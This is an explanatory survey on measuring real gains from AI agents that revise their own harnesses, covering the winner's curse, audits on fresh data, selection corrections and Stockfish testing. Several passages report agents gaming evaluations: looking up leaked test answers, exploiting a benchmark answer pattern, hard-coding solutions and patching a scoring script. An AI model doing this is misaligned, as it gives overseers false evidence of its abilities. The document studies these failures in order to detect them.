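*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch as the simplest kind of search. Autoresearch repeatedly edits one program and keeps each edit that improves a validation score. It kept about 20 changes from about 700 experiments. If all 700 changes had been worthless and their scores unrelated, about six would still have beaten the best earlier score by chance. Small edits to the same program have related scores, so luck can produce many more acceptances. The count alone therefore can't show how many of the 20 changes were real improvements.

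SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also keeps the changes that raise its task performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current version, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves a population of programs. An archive limits the harm from a false acceptance, because the search can return to an earlier version. But the winner's curse still applies if the operator finally picks the agent with the highest score. It does not apply only when scores have no sampling error, such as when a program is scored by the number of multiplications its algorithm needs.

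Srikanth and colleagues' own system, AIDE², improves an agent that does machine learning research. The agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed dollar budget and sees a public score for each solution it tries. AIDE² then grades the agent on private data that the agent never sees, averages over several runs of each task, and adopts a new version if its grade is the highest so far. This rule doesn't require the kind of statistical evidence that PACE and REUSE do. Grading on private data did make a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected versions had beaten the incumbent on the public scores.

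In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 new versions and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four versions. By the formula for new records, 99 worthless and unrelated candidates would produce 4.2 acceptances on average, and the three runs averaged 4.3. Many of the accepted versions may still have been real improvements, but evidence for that has to come from tests outside the run, not from a steady series of new records.

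### Luck in the accepted scores

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured how far the scores of accepted harnesses fell when they reran them. Their loop improved the harness of small Qwen models on travel-planning tasks, using 48 tasks for the search and another 72 for the audit. In each round, a language model wrote two candidate harnesses, and the loop ran each four times on the 48 tasks. After accepting one, the loop ran it four more times and used only the average of the new runs as the reference for the next round.

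In three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the accepted candidates scored 31.6, 32.7 and 32.3 out of 100. Their new averages were 28.2, 28.8 and 30.5, a mean drop of 3 points. An average of four runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so picking the better of two equal candidates would explain a drop of only about 0.6. The rest of the drop probably has other causes. An unchanged harness's score could shift by as much as 5 points between nights, and Tian and colleagues chose these three rounds to illustrate the problem. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the three accepted candidates showed no drop on average.

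Three earlier searches scored each candidate only once. Tian and colleagues ran the first and last harness of each search four times on the same night. The table gives the gains in points.

| Model | Gain in the log | Gain when re-measured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6, reasoning off | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning on | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Tencent hy3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The difference between the columns is probably mostly run-to-run luck. It doesn't measure how well the harness suits the 48 search tasks, because all of these figures come from those tasks. The middle row is the least certain. Single runs of that model varied by up to 7 points, and its search began with the harness from the first row, so the two gains may have different starting points.

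Lucky scores caused two kinds of error in these loops. In a first attempt with hy3, four accepted changes added up to a net loss. In an early search with the 9-billion-parameter model, the loop stored one lucky score as its reference and then rejected eight candidates in a row. Tian and colleagues introduced the fresh measurement after each acceptance to prevent this.

Tian and colleagues' later loop could still accept changes that did nothing. A candidate had to score no more than 2 points below the incumbent and pass some further checks, such as not repeating tool calls much more often. A change with no effect would meet the 2-point condition about 89% of the time. One accepted change switched on a self-check whose instruction file did not exist. Another accidentally removed a limit on identical tool calls. They now require evidence that a candidate's new code ran before the loop evaluates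 it.

### Changes that suit the development tasks

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, studied a loop with no acceptance rule, so selecting revisions that scored well by chance can't explain their results. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards completing levels in few moves compared with human players. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote a harness, played five development games with it, read the records and revised the harness, then repeated the process once. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on 20 other games that never influenced the revisions.

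From the first version to the last, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the development games and by 2.80 points on the other games. The 95% interval for the other games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average effect on new games could be a small loss or a useful gain. The optimism gap, which is the difference between the two gains, was 5.6 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 9.8.

Before the revisions, average scores on the two sets of games were similar, at 26.1 and 24.5. The loop never chose a version by its score, so lucky evaluations were as likely before the revisions as after them and would not create a gap on average. The most likely explanation is that the revisions suited the five games whose records the model had read. Those games may also have been easier to improve on. Leaving out one development game at a time gives estimated gaps from 3.0 to 7.8 points.

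Individual runs varied widely around the average. Fifteen improved on the new games and twelve got worse. When Lehmann and Vahdati tested one final harness ten times on the same 20 games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If the other harnesses are equally noisy, evaluation noise explains only about a quarter of the variance in gains between runs. Repeated tests also confirmed one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17.

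An acceptance rule could have rejected some of these harmful revisions. The models could keep the old harness, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing the version with the best development score in each run would have raised the average gain on new games from 2.8 to 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7) and reduced the number of runs that got worse from twelve to five. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, and its advantage over always using the last version is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a development score can catch large losses even when it exaggerates gains.

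More rounds of self-modification don't necessarily improve an agent's performance. Lehmann and Vahdati cite SEAGym, a 2026 study in which a loop completed 39 of 40 harness updates while its success rate on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

Restricting what a candidate may contain can reduce this kind of tuning. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told the model that edits the harness not to name any task, test or private function from the search tasks, and to write only rules that could apply to unfamiliar software. They added the three parts of their method, HarnessCompass, one at a time, and also compared it with an earlier method, AHE. The table gives the gains in percentage points on the 50 coding tasks used in the search and on 450 others.

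| Method | 50 search tasks | 450 new tasks | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AHE | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Ban, plus the agent's reports on failed tasks | 12.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| All three parts | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |

In the third row, the agent explained how the harness had hindered it on each failed task. These explanations raised the gain on the search tasks but lowered it on new ones, which is consistent with the edits becoming more specific to those failures. The last part of the method develops code changes and instruction changes separately, then merges the useful ones. With this step added, the full method gained 8.8 points on the new tasks.

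Each row describes one search, and the gaps are imprecise because 50 tasks give a noisy estimate. If two harnesses run each task once and get different results on 20% of them, the measured gain has a standard error of about 6 points on 50 tasks and 2 points on 450. The full method's gain on new tasks is about four standard errors above zero, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The drop from 6.8 to 4.2 points is a little more than one standard error.

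HarnessCompass achieved this with a lenient acceptance rule. In each round, it reruns the incumbent and tests one candidate with changed code and one with changed instructions. If the better candidate scores higher than the incumbent, the loop adopts the merged version without testing it first. The full method took only five rounds, so errors had few opportunities to build up.

AHE did worse in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, where its average success rate on held-out command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 63.2% both before and after the search. The paper interprets this as a sign of severe overfitting. But when AHE used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final score, its average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. That 2.1-point gain is smaller than the 2.5-point difference between two experiments that ran the unchanged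 harness with GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 59.4% and 56.9%. The results show that the search found little improvement of any kind, rather than a large improvement that failed to transfer.

### Better agents or more attempts

The same study found much larger gains from repeated attempts. It compared harness evolution with simply trying again, allowing each method five attempts per task. Without access to a task's tests, the model had to choose its final answer from several attempts or submit its last one. With access, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The table shows average success rates over three models, in per cent.

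| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When tests are available, the evolved harness appears to gain more than 11 points over a single attempt, but five independent attempts with the original harness gain more than 14. A loop that reports the best result from several rounds should therefore be compared with the unchanged agent, given the same number of attempts.

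An operator who relies on repeated attempts has to pay for them on every new task, and needs tests or a good judge to pick the right answer. A better harness would keep helping without further search, but on Terminal-Bench the evolved harness was no better on new tasks.

In long games, revising the harness worked better than making repeated attempts with a fixed one. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent that could revise its memory, skills and tools while playing scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for an agent that refined its play with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Both agents were allowed 2,000 actions per game. Changes to memory alone accounted for less than half of the gain with either model. The agents also wrote tools for exploring the games, such as one that compares successive frames. On five longer simulation games, with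 12 hours for each, revising the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

In these experiments, the agent adapted its harness to the same game on which it was then scored. This deliberate task-specific tuning is useful if the agent will keep working in the same environment, but it doesn't show that the revised harness would work better elsewhere. Lehmann and Vahdati tested revised harnesses on other games in the same benchmark, and the average gain of 2.80 points was far smaller than the gain from adapting to each game separately.

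Searches that build on earlier candidates can also beat independent attempts when they stay on one problem. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested Meta's research agent on 30 Kaggle machine learning competitions. The agent writes and improves competition solutions and doesn't change its own code, but it selects among candidates much as a self-improvement loop does. After 72 hours on eight graphics processors, its average percentile rank on the human leaderboard (where 100 is first place) was 76.0 when it modified and combined earlier solutions and 65.2 when it started each solution from scratch. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

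A new harness can also change how much computation the agent uses. In one of Lehmann and Vahdati's runs, two revisions cut the cost from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, while the score on new games fell from 44.0 to 22.0. In another, a revision raised the score from 29.2 to 53.6 at almost the same cost. That gain is better evidence of a good design than a similar gain from a harness that costs four times as much to run. An acceptance log should therefore include cost alongside the score, or the loop should keep the budget fixed, as AIDE² does.

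### When the evaluation is inconsistent

Earlier research agents often got worse during long searches, and researchers attributed this to overfitting. Toledo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much better an agent could do if it chose its final solution by test score instead of validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that this raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody could use the test score this way in a real competition, and the highest test score is partly luck, so these figures are an upper limit on what a better choice among the same solutions could gain.

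In those earlier systems, each agent split the data, wrote its own validation code and reported its own score, so two candidates' scores could come from different examples or different code. A candidate could win because its split happened to be easy. A bug that produced a perfect score could stop further progress, since no later candidate could beat it.

AIRA2 replaces this with a fixed evaluation. Before the search starts, the operators divide the labelled data at random and give the agent 80% for training. A separate program uses another 10% to score every candidate, and the agent sees only the scores. The last 10% is kept out of the search and used only to choose the final solution.

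The agent's results peaked early and then declined with self-reported scores, but kept improving with the fixed evaluation. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the fixed evaluation raised results by 13.0 percentile-rank points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Their results table implies slightly larger differences of 15.0 and 19.7. In the same table, the version with self-reported scores made no progress between those two times, with average ranks of 56.8 and 56.3.

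They argue that inconsistent evaluation caused the decline, rather than overfitting to the search data. They compared choosing the final solution by its score on the 10% of the data used in the search with choosing it by its score on an unused 10%. If the search had badly overfitted, choosing with the unused data should have given much better results. It made little difference, and test results kept rising even when the agent chose by the scores it had been optimising.

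This is good evidence that overfitting did not drive the decline in these competitions. It doesn't show that the search scores were accurate, because a candidate's measured score can rise faster than its true score. The search sets may also have been fairly large. In a competition with 20,000 labelled examples, a tenth is 2,000, while the harness studies used 48 or 50 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computation.

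The experiment also doesn't show which part of the new evaluation helped, because removing it changed the fixed splits, hidden labels, outside scoring and separate data for the final choice all at once. The 18.4 points are therefore the benefit of all four together. A run with fixed splits but self-reported scores would help separate the effect of varying data from that of faulty or manipulated scoring code.

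Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read all the solution code and found problems in five of the 11. In one, which asked questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from a public repository, matched the test questions to their answers and scored 100%. New random splits of the same data would not have exposed this, because the agent could have looked up those answers too.

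A self-modifying agent can also make the evaluation inconsistent by improving it. One task in AIDE²'s selection process had a scoring script that failed on every test case if any one failed. The final agent contained a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but the agent's score may not be fully comparable with those of earlier versions, and part of the recorded rise could come from the repair. To compare the versions fairly, an operator would have to fix the script outside the loop and rescore every version.

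### Gains that carried over

Tian and colleagues found clear gains on their 72 audit tasks, which were new, as well as on the search tasks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 15.8 to 30.1 on the search tasks and from 16.4 to 29.7 on the audit tasks. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it rose by 5.6 points on the search tasks and 11.9 on the audit tasks. The smaller model had often failed to return a usable plan, and the share of its attempts on the audit tasks that produced one rose from 55% to 90%. A fault like this affects so many tasks that a search can correct it without learning anything specific to the test items.

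The loop worked similarly on WebArena-Lite, where an agent completes tasks on websites. It raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 14.1 points on the 48 tasks used in the search and by 8.8 points on 117 new ones. Most of the gain on the search tasks came from one change, which let the model see the last two web pages instead of only the latest. After that change, the agent returned an answer much more often, but its answers were no more likely to be correct. The loop did not help three other small models on travel planning, where their scores after five rounds were within noise of their starting scores.

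On the 450 new coding tasks, HarnessCompass's harness also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the search, from 70.2% to 73.6%. That is less than half the gain with GPT-5.4, the model used in the search. The Sonnet gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the two harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks.

AIDE² has the broadest evidence of transfer. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. ALE-Bench covers programming contests, MLE-Bench covers Kaggle competitions and FML-Bench covers research code. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a weather model, a kind of problem absent from the search tasks. The table gives each result with its standard error. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between columns.

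| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | Weather | FML-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Built by engineers | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the initial one by more than three standard errors on every benchmark except the weather problem, where the result rests on three runs of a single task. It also matched or beat an agent that Srikanth and colleagues' company had developed over two years. Chance selection during the search can't explain these gains, because the loop never used the scores on these benchmarks. A larger budget can't explain them either, because both agents had the same limits on cost or on the number of steps.

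The final agent did use its budget more efficiently. The initial agent put its whole history of attempts into most prompts, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more money for further attempts. The change also fixed a problem where the initial agent's prompts sometimes outgrew the model's context window, which ended five of its 54 runs on FML-Bench early.

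The final agent was also less likely to optimise a misleading measure. On 38 tests, agents wrote faster code for part of a neural network. Srikanth and colleagues then checked whether the code was still faster when used to train a whole model. Most of the apparent speed-up disappeared, or the code crashed, in 55% of cases with the initial agent and 32% with the final one. The rate for the agent built by engineers was 39%, only about three cases more than for the final agent.

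A successful search can still leave useless parts in an agent. The final agent had a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution with a single lucky score. The rule lowered the scores of outliers but never changed their order, so it did not affect any choice in the tests outside the search.

The later accepted changes also contributed less than the earlier ones. The loop accepted five changes by step 47 and two more by step 85. The last two clearly improved the result on ALE-Bench but produced no measurable gain on the other three benchmarks.

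## Checking accepted gains on fresh data

An audit measures a run's gain on items that never influenced the search. It works for any acceptance rule, including the greedy one, and can expose a run whose statistical guarantee depended on a false assumption.

### How to audit a run

1. Before the run starts, draw an audit set at random from the same source as the test set. Store it where neither the agent nor the people steering it can read it.
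2. Log every candidate, including rejected and crashed ones, with its code, its score, the incumbent's score in the same round and its cost.
3. When the search ends, freeze the final version and write down which comparisons the audit will make.
4. Run the starting version and the final version side by side on the audit set.
5. Remove accepted changes from the final version, singly or in groups, and measure how much the score falls.

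If a run is already under way without an audit set, the operator has to collect new items, because the old ones have already shaped the system.

The operator should choose the audit set's size before seeing any results. If the first and last versions get different results on 20% of items, a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points for the difference in their scores takes about 1,900 items, and plus or minus 1 point takes about 7,700.

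### A log with 10 points of gain and an audit with 6

Suppose a loop accepted 20 changes whose measured gains add up to 10 points. On an audit set of 2,000 items, the final version scores 6 points higher than the starting version, and their results differ on 20% of the items. The standard error is about 1 point, so the 95% interval for the true gain runs from about 4 to 8 points.

The optimism gap is 4 points. The log's 10 points are fixed, so all the uncertainty about this run's gap comes from the audit, and the gap's interval runs from about 2 to 6 points. The total improvement is clearly real, but the logged figure is clearly too high. With only 200 audit items, the interval for the gain would run from about 0 to 12 points, so it would remain possible that the run achieved nothing or that the logged figure was accurate.

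Running both versions again on the old test set helps explain the gap. If the gain there is now 7.5 points, lucky runs probably account for about 2.5 of the missing points. The remaining 1.5 points may come from changes that suit the old test items, but an audit with a standard error of 1 point can't establish that.

The audit provides much less information about individual changes. Their average true gain is 0.3 points, but the total would be the same if one change added 6 points and 19 added nothing, or if 15 changes each added 0.6 points and five each subtracted 0.6. Multiplying every logged gain by 0.6 would therefore give the right total but could misstate the gain from every change.

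Removing one change might alter the result on 5% of the items, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points on this audit set. With a 5% error budget divided over 20 removals, removing a change has to lower the score by 1.4 points before the operator can conclude that the change helped. Detecting a 0.3-point effect 80% of the time would take about 34,000 items, even for a single test at the 5% level. Comparing the version after ten changes with the first and last versions is often more useful, because it takes only two tests and shows whether the later changes added anything noticeable.

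Removing one change at a time can also give misleading results when changes interact. If two changes fix the same fault, removing either one alone has no effect. If two changes work only together, removing either one loses the whole gain.

### A forecasting search with a sealed holdout

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added such an audit to a loop based on autoresearch. The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one forecast. A coding agent edited a single script, and a fixed program scored each version on data through 2016. Shin assembled the data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the search ended.

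The table gives forecast errors relative to a simple average of the 23 predictions, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Attempts | Kept | Search data | New data | New data without 2020 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 61 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3 looked better than run 1 on the search data but did worse than the simple average on new data. Runs 1 and 2 kept part of their advantage, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.18 and 0.13) because there are only 36 quarters and forecast errors in neighbouring quarters are correlated.

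Comparing raw errors between the two periods would have been misleading. The simple average's error rose from 1.50 to 2.98 percentage points, mainly because of the pandemic. Without the four quarters of 2020, its error in the new period was 1.12, so the other new quarters were easier to forecast than the old ones.

Shin also tested simpler versions of each method. Run 2's final script adjusted each forecast for the most recent error. Without that adjustment, its relative error was 0.869 on the search data and 0.990 on new data, so the adjustment accounted for most of the script's advantage. A simpler version of run 3, without its final blending step and with slightly different settings, had a relative error of 0.869 on the search data and 1.020 on new data. Run 3's later refinements had improved its score on the search data but made its forecasts on new data worse.

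The log also shows when each of the three runs drifted towards other methods. The instructions prohibited combining the original method with others, but encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The log can't show whether the language model remembered economic events from the holdout period, so Shin treats the holdout as a safeguard rather than proof.

### Why every look uses up the audit set

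An audit result stays unbiased only until someone acts on it. If an operator audits several runs and keeps the best, the winner's curse inflates that run's audited gain too. Resuming a search because the audit was disappointing has a similar effect, since the next version then depends on the audit items. Failed audit tasks also become development data if the proposer reads them.

The operator can look at the fresh data several times if the looks are planned in advance and reveal only whether the system passed. By the same transcript-counting argument used for the test set, five pass-or-fail looks can involve at most 31 different comparisons. With a 5% error budget and a standard error of 1 point, the required gain rises from 1.6 points for a single look to 2.9 for each of five. Splitting the same items into five unopened blocks would require a gain of 5.2 points each time, because each block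 is smaller. But separate blocks are safer if the operator wants to publish a score at every look.

A test set also wears out. The operator should replace it when any of the following happens:

- The run reaches the number of tests or acceptances that the error calculation allowed for.
- The smallest gain that the test can still detect is larger than the gains that new proposals are likely to bring.
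- The proposer gets hold of items, answers or scores that it was not supposed to see.
- The gain on the test set exceeds the gain on an audit block by more than chance would explain.
- The scoring code or the tasks that matter to users change.

Replacing the test set is easiest if the operator collects all the items at the start and divides them at random into blocks, so that the blocks have the same difficulty on average. The loop should run both the incumbent and the starting version on each new block when it comes into use. This ends any lock-in, so the incumbent may score lower than before, and good candidates rejected on the old test set may be worth retesting.

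### Estimates that correct for selection

Without enough fresh data, an operator can still correct the logged gains for the winner's curse. Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average of all candidates, and moves noisy estimates furthest. Its simplest form assumes that true gains and errors are both normally distributed. If true gains have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a measured gain $y$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of the true gain is

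$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,y+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\mu.$$

Both $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ can be estimated from the log. Walters explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods* that $\tau^2$ is the variance of the measured values minus the variance that comes from error. Suppose the measured gains of all candidates average −0.5 points with a variance of 1.56, and each has an error variance of 1. The true gains then have a variance of about 0.56, and the formula gives 36% of the weight to the measurement. A candidate with a measured gain of 2 points has an estimated true gain of 0.4 points. Leaving rejected candidates out of the log would make the average too high and the correction too small.

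Tweedie's formula does the same without assuming that true gains are normally distributed. If $p(y)$ is the density of measured gains across all candidates,

$$E(\text{true gain}\mid y)=y+\sigma^2\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y).$$

When large gains are rare, the density falls as $y$ rises, so the added term is negative. In the example it is −1.6, which again gives 0.4. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines the formula as a correction for the largest of many estimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* reports that geneticists use it for a similar problem because it needs only the distribution of the measured effects. However, estimating the slope of that distribution far out in the tail requires many candidates, and most agent runs have at most a few hundred.

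Both formulas assume that the error in each measured gain averages zero for a candidate with a given true gain. An adaptive search on reused items breaks this assumption, because it builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well partly by chance on the same items. Shrinkage therefore corrects for picking the highest scores but not for adapting to the test set.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a method for searches that end with a shortlist of candidates. SIREN needs items the search did not use. It randomly splits these items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to assign a weight to each candidate and the other half to score the weighted mixture, and it then averages the results across splits. A bootstrap that reweights the items gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from selection.

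The tests of SIREN used maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 11 models and two ways of searching for prompts (random search and the software library DSPy). The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each reported score and a common reference.

| Questions and search | Winner's score on all items | Winner chosen and scored on separate items | SIREN |
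|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The winner's reported score was 1 to 3 points higher than the reference. That score agreed with the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases, while SIREN agreed with it in 167.

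These figures overstate SIREN's advantage, because the reference is the score of SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule also hardly favours the best candidates: with the settings used, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and part of the winner's excess comes from a real lead over the other candidates.

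The difference between the first two result columns is a better measure of luck, because both methods pick a single winner but only one scores it on items that weren't used to choose it. This difference is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. An operator who plans to deploy one winner should score it on separate items, as in the middle column, instead of reporting the average quality of the shortlist.

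### Telling the causes apart

Different faults can produce the same gap between the log and the audit, and some produce no gap. The table lists a check for each fault.

| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | Re-run the first and last versions on the test set | The gain shrinks on the same items |
| Luck with the items | Compare both versions on the audit set | The gain is smaller than in the re-run |
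| Faulty scoring | Score saved outputs with independent code or by hand | The gain shrinks although the outputs are the same |
| Leaked answers | Search the agent's files for test items, and change some items so that their answers change | The agent gives the old answers |
| Different tasks | Run the starting version on the new tasks too | Both versions' scores move |
| Extra computation | Give the starting version the same budget | The starting version catches up |

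The scoring should be checked first, because a fault in it affects the results of all the other checks. Rebuilding the agent from a short description of its changes also helps check for details that suit only the test set.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to measure two of these causes. They start with the original harness $H_0$ and the final harness $\hat H$, and build two more versions. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original with as much computation as the final harness uses, for example from repeated attempts. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the final harness without the shortcuts that an analysis agent found in its code and prompts. A human reviewer approves both. With $S$ for the score on the search tasks, the gain splits into three parts:

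$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overfitting} &= S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),\\
\text{extra computation} &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0),\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).
\end{aligned}$$

The team applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. Together they explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. Because the analysis agent may miss shortcuts, the figure for overfitting is a minimum, and the remainder is the most that could come from improvement that would generalise.

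Some of these shortcuts would pass an ordinary audit. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option saying that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result is provable. That option was right every time, and all three search methods learned to choose it. The same pattern appears in the benchmark's held-out questions, where one final harness correctly answered all 53 questions that included the option but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. A random audit set from the same benchmark would measure the benchmark score correctly, but that score would include the points from the shortcut. Detecting the shortcut requires either separate scores for questions with and without the option, or questions from another source.

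In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, one harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and solved every game used in the search without calling the language model, relying instead on fixed recipes and a list of where objects are usually found. Such harnesses also did almost perfectly on held-out games, even of types not included in the search. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model that wrote the harnesses, already had knowledge of the benchmark. The gain is real for an operator who only cares about new ALFWorld games, but of little use to someone who wants an agent that can handle unfamiliar homes.

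The method has no separate category for chance. Its significance test doesn't correct for picking the best of many harnesses on the same tasks, so gains from lucky picks are counted in the remainder. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search tasks, and the method assigned both gains entirely to the remainder. Both harnesses then scored below the original on held-out tasks. An audit and this kind of attribution therefore catch different errors, and a run with a large gain should have both.

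### Stockfish: new games for every change

Developers of the chess engine Stockfish don't need to ration their test data, because they can always play more games. Volunteers lend computer time to Fishtest, the project's testing system, which plays each proposed change against the current version.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible gains. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, these are 0 and 2 points in the first stage and 0.5 and 2.5 in the second, measured in normalized Elo, a version of the usual chess rating scale that adjusts for how noisy the games are. As results come in, Fishtest divides their probability under the higher gain by their probability under the lower one. The patch passes when the logarithm of this ratio reaches 2.94, a ratio of about 19, and fails when it reaches −2.94. These limits give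 error rates of about 5% in each direction. The test treats each pair of games as one observation, and Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this substantially reduces the computing needed.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the two stages. In the first, each engine has 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. A patch that passes is then tested in games with six times as much thinking time. A patch that has no effect at either speed has less than about a 0.25% chance of passing both stages. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records a patch that passed the first stage after 134,144 games, with 489 more wins than losses, but failed the second after 75,360 games, with 96 more losses than wins. The maintainers adopted it anyway because it helped the engine find checkmates.

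Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* recommends at most four or five attempts at one idea, because more would make it too likely that one passes by luck. Developers may also combine two small patches that narrowly failed and test them together. On a reused test set, the lucky gains from merged edits would add up, but Fishtest tests the merged patch in new games, so earlier luck doesn't count toward its result.

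Even so, the estimated gains of accepted patches add up to more than the real gain, because the estimates are unbiased only across all patches, including those that failed. In *Stockfish patches* (2019), a thread on a computer-chess forum, Uri Blass added up the published estimates for December 2018 and January 2019 and got about 42 Elo. In June 2019, after almost five more months of patches, a direct match of 40,000 games against the release from before December 2018 showed a gain of only 24 Elo, plus or minus 1.8. The total was rough, because Blass counted some patches without an estimate as zero, but the gap is far larger than the match's margin of error.

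Another participant, Michel, replied that the true effects of about 6,000 patches fitted a normal distribution with a mean of −1.0 Elo and a standard deviation of 1.1. By that estimate, only about 18% of the patches made the engine stronger. The distribution can also be used to correct measured gains. If an accepted patch has a measured gain of 3 Elo with a standard error of 1.5, the shrinkage formula gives an estimated true gain of 0.4 Elo, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the patch does not make the engine stronger.

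Blass wanted to play a fixed-length match after each accepted patch to get an unbiased estimate of its effect. Michel replied that Fishtest was never meant to measure patches precisely, and that the same games could be used to test more patches or detect smaller gains. Stockfish instead measures total progress with regression tests, which are long matches against a fixed earlier release. By this kind of comparison, Stockfish 18 is up to 46 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17.

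Test games start from a fixed collection of openings, so this part of the data repeats. Stockfish's developers have found several times that the current version does relatively better with the collection used to select its patches. Playing fresh games removes the luck of individual results, but testing with different openings is the only way to measure how much of the gain depends on the old ones.
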